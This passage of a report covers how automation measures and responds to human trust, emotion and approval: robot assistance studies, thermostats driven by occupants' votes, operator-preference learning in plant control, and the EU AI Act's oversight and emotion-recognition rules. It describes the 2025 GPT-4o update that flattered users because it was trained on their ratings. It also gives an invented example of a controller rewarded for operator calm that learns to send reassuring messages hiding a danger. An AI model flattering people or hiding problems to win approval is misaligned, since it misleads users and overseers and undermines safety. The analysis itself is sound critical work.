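*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes computer simulations in which a robot received an extra reward for gaining trust. The reward did not harm the team's long-term performance when trust was high at the start, but when trust was low, a robot that persisted in trying to gain it made the team perform worse. The people were simulated, so the results depend on the model of human behaviour, but they show how trying to gain trust can conflict with the task.

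Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, used estimates of trust to decide when a robot should ask for help. The robot collected objects from shelves while a supervisor also tracked a moving ball on another screen. A successful collection earned three points, a failure cost four, a request for help earned one, and an interruption earned none. On difficult objects the robot succeeded 75% of the time, so an uninterrupted attempt was worth

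0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points

on average. Leaving aside the tracking task and later effects on trust, the robot should ask for help when the chance of an interruption is above 20%, because an attempt is then worth less than one point.

In a test with five people, the median score was 65.75, compared with 57 when the robot never asked for help, and people interrupted it 16 times instead of 23. The sample is too small to show much, but asking for help also seemed to restore trust after a failure, which is a more honest way to earn trust than starting with the easy objects. This robot asks partly because the supervisor is likely to step in anyway, but plant automation should ask because it is likely to be wrong, even if the operator trusts it completely.

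Calibration can be written as a difference:

trust gap = operator's trust − automation's trustworthiness

A system that only raises trust can widen or narrow the gap between the operator's trust and the AI's score, while one that calibrates trust tries to bring that gap close to zero. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that tracks trust and the score as a person works with AI. One participant began with trust of 0.658 in an AI that scored 0.925, a gap of −0.267. The AI's score then fell to 0.730 while the participant's trust stayed the same, so the gap shrank to −0.072, and calibration improved only because the AI had got worse. The participant's trust later rose to 0.876 although the AI had not improved, and the gap became +0.146.

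People's trust hardly changed when the machine's performance declined, so a control loop that measured only the operator would have missed the decline. Measuring the difference between trust and performance also requires a good estimate of performance, and an aid's score in past tests may be a poor guide to how it performs in a fault that nobody tested.

### Help for frustrated robot operators

*Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment with a robot that responds to its operator's emotional state. Operators guided two robot arms by moving a matching pair, and watched the work through a camera. They put blocks into a cup, placed test tubes in a rack, and held a tube with one arm while inserting a block with the other.

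The system estimates the operator's state from video of the face, heart signals and arm movements. It gives each of seven states a percentage, with all seven adding up to 100%, and sums those for frustration, stress, fatigue and sadness. If this sum stays above a threshold for one second, the robot takes over one pair of arms and moves them towards the next object. Calming down does not by itself end the robot's assistance.

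Thirty people took part, in three groups of ten. One group had no help, one had help that depended on the geometry of the task, and one had help that depended on the operator's estimated state. After each task, participants watched recordings of themselves and labelled how they had felt at selected moments. Liang and colleagues counted "focused" and "happy" as productive states.

| | No help | Help based on geometry | Help based on estimated state |
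|---|---|---|---|
| Productive states | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Neutral | 29.9% | 19.6% | 9.9% |
| Negative states | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Share of the test-tube task completed | 53% | 57% | 40% |
| Average time on the test-tube task | 155 seconds | 134 seconds | 140 seconds |

Liang and colleagues report that their system increased productive states by up to 39.7% in relative terms, from 56.7% with no help to 79.2%. Compared with help based on geometry, the increase was 11%, and negative states were slightly more common. Most of the gain came from people who would otherwise have felt neutral.

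Task results did not improve when help depended on the operator's estimated state. The group that received this help completed the smallest share of the test-tube task, which was the hardest. They were faster than the group with no help but slower than the group with geometry-based help. Liang and colleagues describe performance as comparable, which is reasonable for groups of ten, because a few clumsy participants could account for the difference. But the small groups also weaken the evidence that participants felt better. Each group contained different people, and some may simply have been more cheerful or labelled their own recordings more generously.

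Participants with the state-based system felt more in control, rating this 7.4 out of 10 compared with 5.8 for those who had no help. They also rated their mental workload higher on the first task, 6.2 compared with 4.3. Learning to work with a robot that sometimes takes over is extra work, and some people in the geometry-based group did not notice the messages announcing help, so they struggled against the arms. Feeling focused and in control has value, even if it does not mean that participants put more test tubes into the rack.

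### How wrong and how late the estimates are

It is unclear whether the robot in that experiment helped when people were frustrated, because its estimate of their state matched their own labels only 25.9% of the time. The estimate was more accurate than those of four other methods, but people spent most of their time focused, so a program that always answered "focused" would probably have been right more than half the time. Facial expressions caused some of the errors, since some people looked tense when they were concentrating well and others smiled when they were confused.

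Rare states are especially hard to detect. Suppose that an operator is in a negative state 11% of the time, and that a much better detector recognises 80% of those moments but also raises a false alarm in 20% of the others. Of all the moments it flags, only

(0.11 × 0.8) ÷ (0.11 × 0.8 + 0.89 × 0.2) = 33%

would be genuine. Two times out of three, the automation would interrupt someone who was working well.

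Waiting longer reduces false alarms but delays the response. The robot waited one second, the Sheffield system averaged over 128 seconds, and an earlier brain index that Di Flumeri and colleagues describe used 40 seconds. If the errors in successive readings are independent, averaging over 128 seconds instead of 40 reduces random error by a factor of √(128 ÷ 40), or about 1.8, but more than triples the delay. Averaging does not resolve ambiguity about what a signal means, so a low brain index is as hard to interpret after two minutes as after ten seconds.

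The best recent estimates still vary greatly from person to person. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) estimated trust, perceived risk and workload in 20 people who used an automated driving simulator. Its method uses a separate model for each person and produces a range in which each state should lie, rather than a single value. Participants also occasionally rated their own states at junctions.

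The results cover 14 people. They exclude two who crashed and three who never changed how they used the automation during the first part of the drive, which left nothing to learn from. The estimated range agreed with people's own ratings at least 75% of the time for 11 of the 14, and 50% of the time for the worst two. The percentages suggest that most people gave only about four ratings to check the estimates against. A wide range is also more likely to include a person's rating. One person's estimate always agreed with the ratings but covered 38% of all possible states on average, so it gave little information about how that person felt. Another person's estimate covered only 0.4% and still always agreed.

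The states that influenced behaviour also differed between people. One driver tended to use the automation when trust was high and perceived risk was low, while workload did not seem to matter. A system that adjusted to workload would therefore have been tracking the wrong state for that driver. The method was better at predicting whether people would use the automation. Its predictions a minute ahead averaged 0.82 on a common measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. But the simulated automation never made a mistake, so the experiment could not show whether the method detects drivers who trust a failing system. Jeevanandam and Jain leave using the method in a control loop to future work.

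Ting and colleagues also thought that adjusting the weights of their rules would not be enough to deal with individual differences. A later Sheffield thesis, *Operator functional state modelling and adaptive control of automation in human-machine systems* (Torres Salomao, 2016), added pupil width as a sign of stress and presented a model that adapts to each person as it runs. In tests on ten people, the model outperformed other methods. The participants did mental arithmetic, and the system changed the difficulty of the sums in response to stress. A control room system cannot adjust difficulty this way, because the difficulty of a fault depends on the plant.

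### Why factories do not use these loops yet

*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) reviews 39 papers on systems that monitor workers and adapt to them. It found no system validated in an industrial setting that measured workers' state live, used the measurements to change tasks or schedules, and let workers respond to the changes. The review covers only published research, mostly on manufacturing, so a company could be using such a system without having described it publicly.

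Some parts of such systems already exist. In one factory study that Pereira and colleagues describe, 43 workers wore sensors, and models used the data to predict physical fatigue and display it as a continuous score. Nobody's work was changed in response to the score, and models trained on one demographic group performed much worse on others. Mental workload is even harder to measure in a factory because movement disturbs brain recordings.

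Pereira and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. Researchers who develop sensors rarely work with those who design schedules. Estimates of a worker's state are noisy and specific to each person, while scheduling software requires definite numbers. A proper test requires access to a working factory, which is expensive and difficult to arrange. They also warn that workers may distrust a system that uses their body signals if nobody explains how, because they fear for their privacy or their jobs. European law also limits the use of AI to read emotions at work.

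Before fitting operators with body sensors, a plant could test a simpler trigger for adaptive automation. At Toledo, a system could have reacted to the alarm rate alone by calling for more staff or filtering repeated alarms. Body sensors would be worth their cost only if they detected overload earlier or more reliably than the alarm rate does, and none of these experiments compared the two.

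## Systems that take people's approval as their measure of success

A control system can take account of people's feelings by using body sensors or, more cheaply, by asking them. Some heating and cooling systems set the temperature from occupants' votes, and some AI chatbots learn partly from users' ratings. Both use approval to measure the system's performance. This makes sense when people's approval is the goal, as it largely is for the temperature of an office. In a chemical plant, a controller that relied on approval could keep the operators content while the process went wrong.

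### Heating a building by vote

Building managers often choose a temperature with a formula called the predicted mean vote, which estimates how warm people will feel on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). The formula needs the air temperature, humidity and air speed, as well as people's clothing and activity, and managers usually have to guess those last two. *Field Study of Thermal Environment Acceptability Using Ostracon Voting Device* gave 90 office workers a button for complaints, and the workers found conditions unacceptable even within the range that should have been comfortable.

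Erickson and Cerpa (2012), in *Thermovote*, let 39 people in a university office and laboratory in California vote by phone or on a website. People were poor at naming the temperature they liked, typically missing by 3.8°F (about 2°C), so the system asks only how warm they feel. Every ten minutes, it takes each person's latest vote and averages over everyone who has voted that day. It counts silence as neutral, because people rarely bother to report that they are comfortable. It then looks for the air temperature at which

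predicted vote + average actual vote = 0

If people vote −1 on average, the system raises the setpoint to the temperature at which the formula predicts +1. The ordinary controls then heat the room to that setpoint, and the system doesn't change the setpoint again until the room is close to it. Without this wait, people who were still cold would keep voting, the setpoint would keep rising, and the room would overshoot.

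| Office staff | Fixed temperature | Schedule learned from the first week's votes | Live votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt neutral | 0% | 19% | 67% |
| At least somewhat satisfied | 25% | 67% | 100% |

Live voting also used 10.1% less energy than the fixed temperature. The comparison is not strict, because the same people tried the three methods in different weeks and knew which one they were using. People may also be pleased simply to have a say. In the laboratory, 80% were satisfied after five months of live voting, although only 38% or 53% felt neutral (Erickson and Cerpa give both figures).

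A newer system in Singapore, described in *Occupant-Feedback-Integrated Model Predictive Control for Air Conditioning* (Sreenivasan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reacts more cautiously. It counts votes every 18 minutes and ignores them unless at least 20% of a zone's estimated occupants have voted. If "too hot" votes are more than double the "too cold" votes, or the reverse, the system moves its target by 0.2 on the comfort scale, but never more than 0.5 from neutral. In 82.4% of cases, the temperature moved in the direction people had asked for.

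Energy use was about 12% lower on days with complaints than on similar days without any. This is odd, because most complaints were that the rooms were too hot, and extra cooling should use more energy. Carbon dioxide levels were also slightly lower on days with complaints, so there may have been fewer people in the building.

### Few voters, late responses and drifting votes

Most occupants hardly ever vote. *An IoT Framework for Building Energy Optimization Using Machine Learning-based MPC* (Morteza, Nazari and Pahlevani, 2024) reports 140 votes from 24 rooms in 126 days, or about one a day. *Upscaling participatory thermal sensing* (Sanguinetti, Pritoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheme at the University of California, Davis, that collected 12,000 reports from more than 100 buildings in 23 months, or about five per building a month. The paper concludes that this was too few for automatic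 control, because when a building sends no reports, software cannot tell whether it is empty, people are comfortable, or they do not use the app.

People can also be uncomfortable without complaining. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), the occupants of a home complained only three times in the 30 days that a controller that learned by trial and error ran their heating. The controller gave comfort more weight after the first complaint. Even so, the home averaged 18.3°C, while the occupants' stated preferences averaged 19.5°C. When they made the other two complaints, the room was at exactly the 18°C they had said they wanted at that time of day, so their stated preferences were not fully reliable either.

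Some systems treat the absence of complaints as approval. *Model-free HVAC control using occupant feedback*, by Purdon, Kusy and colleagues, describes a system that lets the setpoint drift slowly towards the outdoor temperature until someone complains. This saves energy, but it usually means that someone gets cold and presses a button.

People who vote may exaggerate how warm or cold they feel. Under Thermovote's rules, one person who feels slightly cool but votes "cold" (−3) cancels out three colleagues who honestly vote "slightly warm" (+1 each). A three-point scale would prevent this, but it would not record whether most people were slightly warm or very hot. Morteza and colleagues call extreme requests "emotional feedback" and suggest ignoring them, which could be a mistake if a request is extreme because the heating has failed.

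Buildings also respond slowly. In the building Morteza and colleagues studied, the air temperature took 13 minutes to start changing after the heating came on. Votes go out of date too. Thermovote's learned schedule made one part of the office too warm, probably because it was based on an atypical week. With live votes, the weekly changes to the setpoint grew again when spring turned to summer.

### Why votes suit comfort and not pressure

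Comfort is a feeling, so a vote comes close to measuring it directly. Erickson and Cerpa write that people are 100% accurate about their own comfort. This overlooks exaggeration, but a temperature reading cannot disprove that someone feels cold. An operator, however, can easily be wrong about the pressure in a reactor, and the pressure at which the vessel bursts does not depend on the operator's mood or attention.

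Building control systems also use votes only to choose the target temperature. A thermometer still measures whether the room has reached it, and fixed limits can stop people from voting for a harmful temperature. If the system misjudges what people want, they are uncomfortable for a while and vote again.

Plant operators' preferences deserve the same respect. They may reasonably prefer a slow, smooth change from one product to another over a fast one that needs constant attention, if both keep the plant within its limits. Their approval can help to choose between safe ways of running a plant, but the safety of each has to be established by other means.

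### How user ratings made a chatbot flatter people

The best-documented case of a system going wrong by pursuing people's approval involves a chatbot. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model's replies were noticeably more flattering, and they also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation.

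OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training process scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

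OpenAI's account does not give the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen.

| | Main signal | User rating | Score if ratings count for 20% | Score if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Flattering answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Users' ratings are the same in both cases, but training favours the honest answer in the first and the flattering one in the second. With these numbers, training switches to favouring the flattering answer once ratings count for more than a third of the score.

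Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. But the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between two responses, and how much people used the model. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no specific test for it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users liked it.

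By Sunday 27 April, early usage and other signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' reactions had helped cause the problem, but OpenAI's staff also used them as evidence in identifying it.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. The plans do not include giving up user ratings, which OpenAI still considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

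In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People rate a reply when they read it, often before they can know whether the advice was good. This is the company's early explanation of its own mistake. The update changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish a test isolating the ratings' effect. It says only that the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

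### What industrial systems learn from operators

Researchers have proposed several ways for industrial controllers to learn from operators' approval. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, work with model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly forecasts the process and chooses the best next move. A person compares two runs of the process, A and B, and says which is better. After many comparisons, the software learns a cost for each run that predicts the person's choices:

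P(person prefers A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(cost of A − cost of B))

If A has a cost of 2 and B a cost of 3, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%. The controller then chooses the moves with the lowest learned cost. The person's approval determines what counts as a good run, but the controller starts every forecast from the measured process state and considers only moves within fixed physical limits.

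Krupa and colleagues tested this on a simulation of three weights connected by springs, with a formula in place of the person. The results show that the method can learn a consistent preference, but not how well it works when a tired operator changes his mind. Learning a controller better than those in the training examples took hundreds of comparisons. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) reduced that number in simulation by mainly using pairs for which the software's prediction was uncertain. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes a similar method that other researchers used to tune a controller, also in simulation.

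In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), an operator presses a button to guide an industrial assembly robot by hand, and the robot trains on the correction. Operators intervene often at first and less as the robot improves. But they would also intervene less if they stopped paying attention, so a drop in interventions does not by itself show that the robot has improved.

Power grid researchers have similar plans. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) proposed an assistant that learns from operators' behaviour and feedback. *A Reinforcement Learning Engine with Reduced Action and State Space* (2024) describes retraining on operators' negative feedback as ongoing work.

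The commercial plant advisory systems with published descriptions mostly rate their advice by its effect on the process. Control Global's *AI reduces time-to-value in advanced process control* (2026) reports that Honeywell's APC Operator Assistant ranks five possible actions by their calculated effect on the plant's overall objective. The operator can accept them, reject them or change them, for example by lowering a suggested limit from 250 to 240. Honeywell is also developing an agent that monitors how operators use the controllers, but it takes its recommended limits from the past run that scored highest in similar conditions. According to Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, AspenTech's system simulates different options and ranks them by how close each comes to a target.

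ABB's *smooth operation* describes software that comes closer to learning from operators' judgement. It analyses a log of operators' past interventions and turns them into written guidance for others. This guidance can pass on bad habits to beginners as well as good ones, because the log records what operators did, not whether they were right to do it.

None of these descriptions shows a working plant that retrains its advisory system on operators' ratings, acceptances or overrides. Nobody appears to have traced a plant accident to such retraining, but so few plants seem to do it that the absence of known accidents is little evidence of safety.

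People's acceptance of automated advice is an unreliable measure of whether it is correct. In one Berlin experiment, 74% of students followed a wrong automated diagnosis, and software that treated acceptance as success would have counted each of those responses as a success. Rejections are unreliable too. Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at Dow, told Chemical Processing that operators are obliged to switch off a system whose behaviour they can't explain, because they have to keep the plant safe. Sometimes the advice they reject this way will be correct.

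### A warming vessel

In an invented example, a vessel is at 80°C and warms by 0.5°C a minute. A trip shuts the plant down at 95°C, which the vessel will reach after (95 − 80) ÷ 0.5 = 30 minutes unless something adds cooling.

One controller measures the temperature and adds cooling at 82°C. Another adds cooling only when the operator seems uneasy, as measured by a rating button or body signals. The operator becomes uneasy when an alarm sounds at 90°C, and the second controller acts after the unease has lasted for a full five-minute averaging window.

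| | Controller acts after | Temperature by then | Time left before the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature loop | 4 minutes | 82°C | 26 minutes |
| Unease loop, operator notices the alarm at once | 25 minutes | 92.5°C | 5 minutes |
| Unease loop, trusting operator notices 10 minutes late | Would be 35 minutes | Trip at 95°C after 30 minutes | None |

**Delay.** The unease loop acts at a temperature of

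90 + 0.5 × (minutes before the operator notices + 5)

so an operator who takes five minutes to notice is already too late. If the vessel warmed by 1°C a minute, even one who noticed at once would be too late. Cooling also takes time to work, so the five minutes left in the best case may not be enough. The trip should still protect the vessel, but the controller has used up almost all the time in which someone could have saved production, and trips can fail.

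A shorter averaging window or an earlier alarm would help. But if the alarm sounded at 82°C, the operator's unease would only track the temperature, more slowly and less reliably than the thermometer does, so the designers might as well connect the thermometer to the controller.

**Different plant states, same approval.** The operator can be equally calm in three very different situations.

| State of the plant | Operator | What the plant needs |
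|---|---|---|
| Steady at 80°C | Calm | Nothing |
| At 88°C and rising, with no alarm yet | Calm | More cooling |
| At 93°C, with a sensor stuck at 80°C | Calm | More cooling and a sensor repair |

A controller that receives only "calm" has to respond to all three in the same way, so its response will be wrong for at least one. More training data cannot fix this, because the input is the same in each case. The lamp at Three Mile Island had a similar flaw, because it looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open. A temperature loop with no other reading would also miss the stuck sensor, but adding a second sensor could reveal the fault, while adding a second calm operator looking at the same screen could not.

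**Reward for reassurance.** Now suppose that the controller can also choose which messages the operator sees, and that its training gives it one point for every minute the operator stays calm. In this version of the example, the temperature levels off by itself 95% of the time. An early warning prompts the operator to add cooling but causes ten minutes of unease, so the controller earns 50 points in an hour. A message that the warming is normal keeps the operator calm for the whole hour, except in the 5% of cases where the vessel trips after 30 minutes and the operator is uneasy for the other 30. On average, the reassuring message earns

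60 − 0.05 × 30 = 58.5 points

so training favours it, even though it allows a trip one time in 20. The controller does not need any intention to deceive. The designers could subtract points for each trip, but the penalty would have to be more than 170 points to make the warning the better choice. It would also work only because it depends on what happened to the plant and not on how the operator felt.

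This fault is most serious when the software controls messages, alarms or explanations, as an AI adviser does. A controller that can only move a cooling valve has fewer ways to reassure anyone, but it might still learn to hold the vessel at 89.9°C, just below the alarm threshold.

### What operators notice that instruments miss

The best reason to listen to operators is that they know things no instrument in the plant measures. They notice smells and unusual sounds, and they often know which sensors to doubt. At Toledo, field workers heard a relief valve hammering and asked to bypass the shaking pipe before it broke.

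Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer, gave Chemical Processing another example. An operator knew a cooling fan's belt had broken and realised the automatic controller would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the plant's feed. He adjusted the controller's model to hold the feed steady during the repair, and the unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. Another operator, on the same type of unit, could say only that the controller had cut the feed.

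Building staff at Davis used occupants' complaints to decide where to look for faults, then used readings and inspections to find the cause. They compared each complaint with the room's temperature, airflow and valve positions, and found stuck valves or dampers about a dozen times. In one basement classroom, 31 people complained over 79 days. Staff discovered that all four units supplying air had the wrong programming after a repair, which left three of them delivering too little air. In another case, a closed vent made one room too warm and the next too cold, and the building's monitoring software could not detect it.

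A sudden run of "warm" votes also led the Thermovote team to an air unit that had locked into a default state and was rejecting commands. The team then added an automatic check that each unit had accepted its new setpoint, so they could find such faults without waiting for people to get too hot.

Reports like these usually contain more information than silence does. In another invented example, a plant has a 1% chance of a small gas leak on a given shift. Operators report a smell in 60% of shifts with a leak and in 2% of shifts without one. After a report, the chance of a leak is

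(0.01 × 0.6) ÷ (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 23%

If nobody reports a smell, the chance of a gas leak falls only from 1% to 0.4%, so silence is a poor reason to switch off the gas detector. A report justifies sending someone with a detector, even though about three in four reports will be false alarms.

A plant can build this difference into its rules. An operator's report could start an inspection, raise an alarm or move the process to a safer setting, but the plant should never cancel a measured alarm or raise a trip limit because an operator is calm. If an operator says that a sensor is wrong, the crew can check it against a second instrument, and the trip should stay active while they do. Software could also learn from such reports if engineers trained it on what the inspection found instead of on whether the operator was satisfied.

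## European law and official guidance: required oversight and limits on reading emotions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers some systems that advise operators or monitor their state. It requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively, and it bans most AI that infers workers' emotions. As of December 2026, the ban applies, but the EU has postponed the oversight requirement until at least December 2027. Security agencies in seven countries have also published non-binding guidance on using AI in industrial plants.

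### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, but not of conventional control loops like the one on the distillation column. Most of the duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must build in safeguards or tell the deployer, the company that uses the system, which ones to put in place. How extensive the safeguards must be depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and where the deployer uses it.

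*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, lists five things that people overseeing the system must be able to do.

| What overseers must be able to do | Example in a control room |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies | Know which faults an AI adviser can diagnose |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a clear diagnosis may be wrong |
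| Interpret the output correctly | Tell a forecast temperature from a measured one |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Reject a recommended nitrogen flow |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Switch off an AI controller without losing control of the plant |

Stopping an AI system safely can be difficult in a plant that runs continuously. If an operator switches off an AI controller that has been cooling a reactor, another controller or a person has to take over the cooling at once. The safety of using the stop button therefore depends on how well they do this.

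The requirement on automation bias is weak. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, but knowing this does not stop them from doing so. Most students in one of the Berlin experiments followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning.

Article 14 also sets no minimum for how often overseers must catch a wrong output, so it is unclear how to test for compliance, which is the subject of the 2025 paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. No equivalent rule applies to industrial plants.

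### Which AI in a plant counts as high-risk?

The Act's list of high-risk uses of AI includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic, and in critical digital infrastructure such as cloud computing centres. An AI adviser in a power station could qualify, but oil refining and chemical production are not on the list, so an adviser like the one in the formaldehyde experiments would not qualify this way. It could still be high-risk if it were a safety component of a product, such as some pressure equipment, for which EU law requires a third-party assessment.

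*Recital 55* of the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the general definition of a safety component to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended only to assist users, improve performance or automate work do not count. This gives suppliers a reason to sell an advisory system as an efficiency tool, even if operators will depend on it in an emergency.

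The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples based on its draft guidelines.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Warns grid operators of a likely outage so that they can switch loads |
| Acts as a pressure sensor in a water system | Predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance |
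| Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Guides robots that patrol a heating plant and can only detect problems |

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes the category as narrow. Its boundary is also unclear, since the two grid systems in the table both detect problems and leave the decision to a person, yet only one is high-risk. The European Commission reasons that the outage warning is not high-risk because it is one precaution among several, the grid can run safely without it, and a false warning does not itself cause an outage.

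That reasoning doesn't account for problems the detector misses. Operators who have worked with a good detector for months may take the absence of a warning as proof that all is well, as many of the Berlin students did. Independent safeguards might still prevent an outage, but the operator might not catch the problem.

Article 14 mentions automation bias "in particular" for systems that give people information or recommendations. Many such systems in infrastructure would not be high-risk under the draft, so the article would not apply to them.

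### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Not to use AI to infer emotions at work, outside the exceptions | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
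| To support staff in learning about AI | Applies, but the Omnibus weakened it |
| To tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 14, for listed uses such as electricity supply | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for safety components of regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

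Under the training duty, companies originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, which is an easier requirement to meet. A separate duty for deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority has been postponed, along with other duties.

The Omnibus moved machinery out of the main high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

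Many systems will be exempt from Article 14 for longer. If a provider puts a listed system on the market before 2 December 2027, the article will apply only after a significant change to its design. The European Parliament and Council explain that this exemption covers every later unit of the same model. A supplier could therefore sell its first AI adviser to a power company in November 2027 and install identical units in other power stations in 2032 without meeting the oversight requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

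### Emotion, fatigue and written text

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits companies from selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. EU lawmakers were concerned about the unequal power of employers and workers, and about the technology's unreliability. The robot that responded to frustration made inaccurate estimates, which gives some support to the concern about reliability.

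The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how it interprets the ban. They are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the ban, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

| Inferring an emotion from biometric data | Outside the ban |
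|---|---|
| Concluding from a frown that an employee is angry | Recording that someone is frowning |
| Measuring anxiety or boredom with a wearable device | Detecting fatigue, pain or illness |
| Inferring mood from the way someone types | Inferring mood from the words they wrote |

The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly, so a company cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude". But the Act's recitals do not count physical states such as fatigue as emotions, for example when a system detects tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents.

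The Act defines biometric data as personal data derived from someone's physical or behavioural characteristics. The guidelines include faces, voices, eye movements, heartbeats, brain signals and typing rhythm, which covers nearly every sensor that researchers have used on operators, but exclude written text. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data. The Commission limits the ban to systems that use such data so that it is consistent with the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. This interpretation is reasonable, but a court could reject it.

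The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. A system used for therapy must be a certified medical device, and software to detect burnout or depression among staff remains illegal. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not property. Employers must show that the system is strictly necessary and that nothing less intrusive would achieve the same purpose. They must also limit how long and on whom they use it, and cannot reuse the data to judge anyone's performance.

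General stress monitoring fails this test, but the guidelines allow an employer to measure stress or lack of concentration where either would pose a specific danger, for example when people work with dangerous machines or chemicals.

### Three systems in a control room

Suppose a plant wants to install three systems. The first sounds an alarm when a camera detects drooping eyelids. The second scores operators' frustration from their faces and takes over some of their work when the score is high. The third infers mood from written shift logs.

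| System | Likely position under the ban | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue alarm | Allowed | Whether it also infers boredom or stress |
| Frustration camera | Prohibited unless the safety exception applies | Whether the plant can show that it needs the camera |
| Mood of shift logs | Allowed on the Commission's interpretation | Whether a court would limit the ban to biometric data |

The fatigue alarm is the clearest case, because it resembles the Act's example of tired pilots and drivers. It would become doubtful if the supplier added a score for boredom, which the Commission treats as an emotion. Boredom and fatigue can be hard to separate, as they were with the Sheffield brain index. The guidelines also suggest, in a footnote, that a system a company sells may be judged by whether its technology can infer emotions, so switching off an emotion feature might not be enough for the supplier.

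The frustration camera infers an emotion from faces at work, so it needs the safety exception. A chemical plant could argue that a frustrated operator might make a mistake that releases a toxic gas. This argument comes close to the Commission's allowance for dangerous chemicals, but the Commission mentions stress and concentration rather than frustration, and a control-room operator doesn't handle the chemicals directly.

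Necessity is a bigger obstacle, because the plant would have to explain why it could not use the alarm rate, which needs no camera. If the evidence is no better than that from the robot-arm experiment, the camera probably fails the test. With better evidence it might pass, but the plant would then have a high-risk system, because emotion recognition is on the Act's list. The duty to tell operators about the camera would apply now, and Article 14 would apply to a new system from December 2027.

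A simulator might be a better place for emotion recognition. The guidelines allow a call centre to use it for personal training if the results do not reach the people responsible for staffing decisions and do not affect the employment relationship. A plant could probably use it to train operators under the same conditions.

Under the Commission's interpretation, the ban does not cover software that infers emotion from typed shift logs, because it analyses only the words. The ban would cover the software if it also analysed typing speed or the voice in a recorded handover. It is less clear how the ban applies to handwritten logs. The words are text, but the guidelines list signatures among behavioural biometrics, so the ban would probably cover software that inferred anger from pen strokes.

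Although the log software falls outside the ban, the Act's high-risk list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour, and data protection law still applies to all three systems. Operators who know that software is judging their mood may also write blander logs, leaving out doubts about a sensor or valve that the next shift needs to know about.

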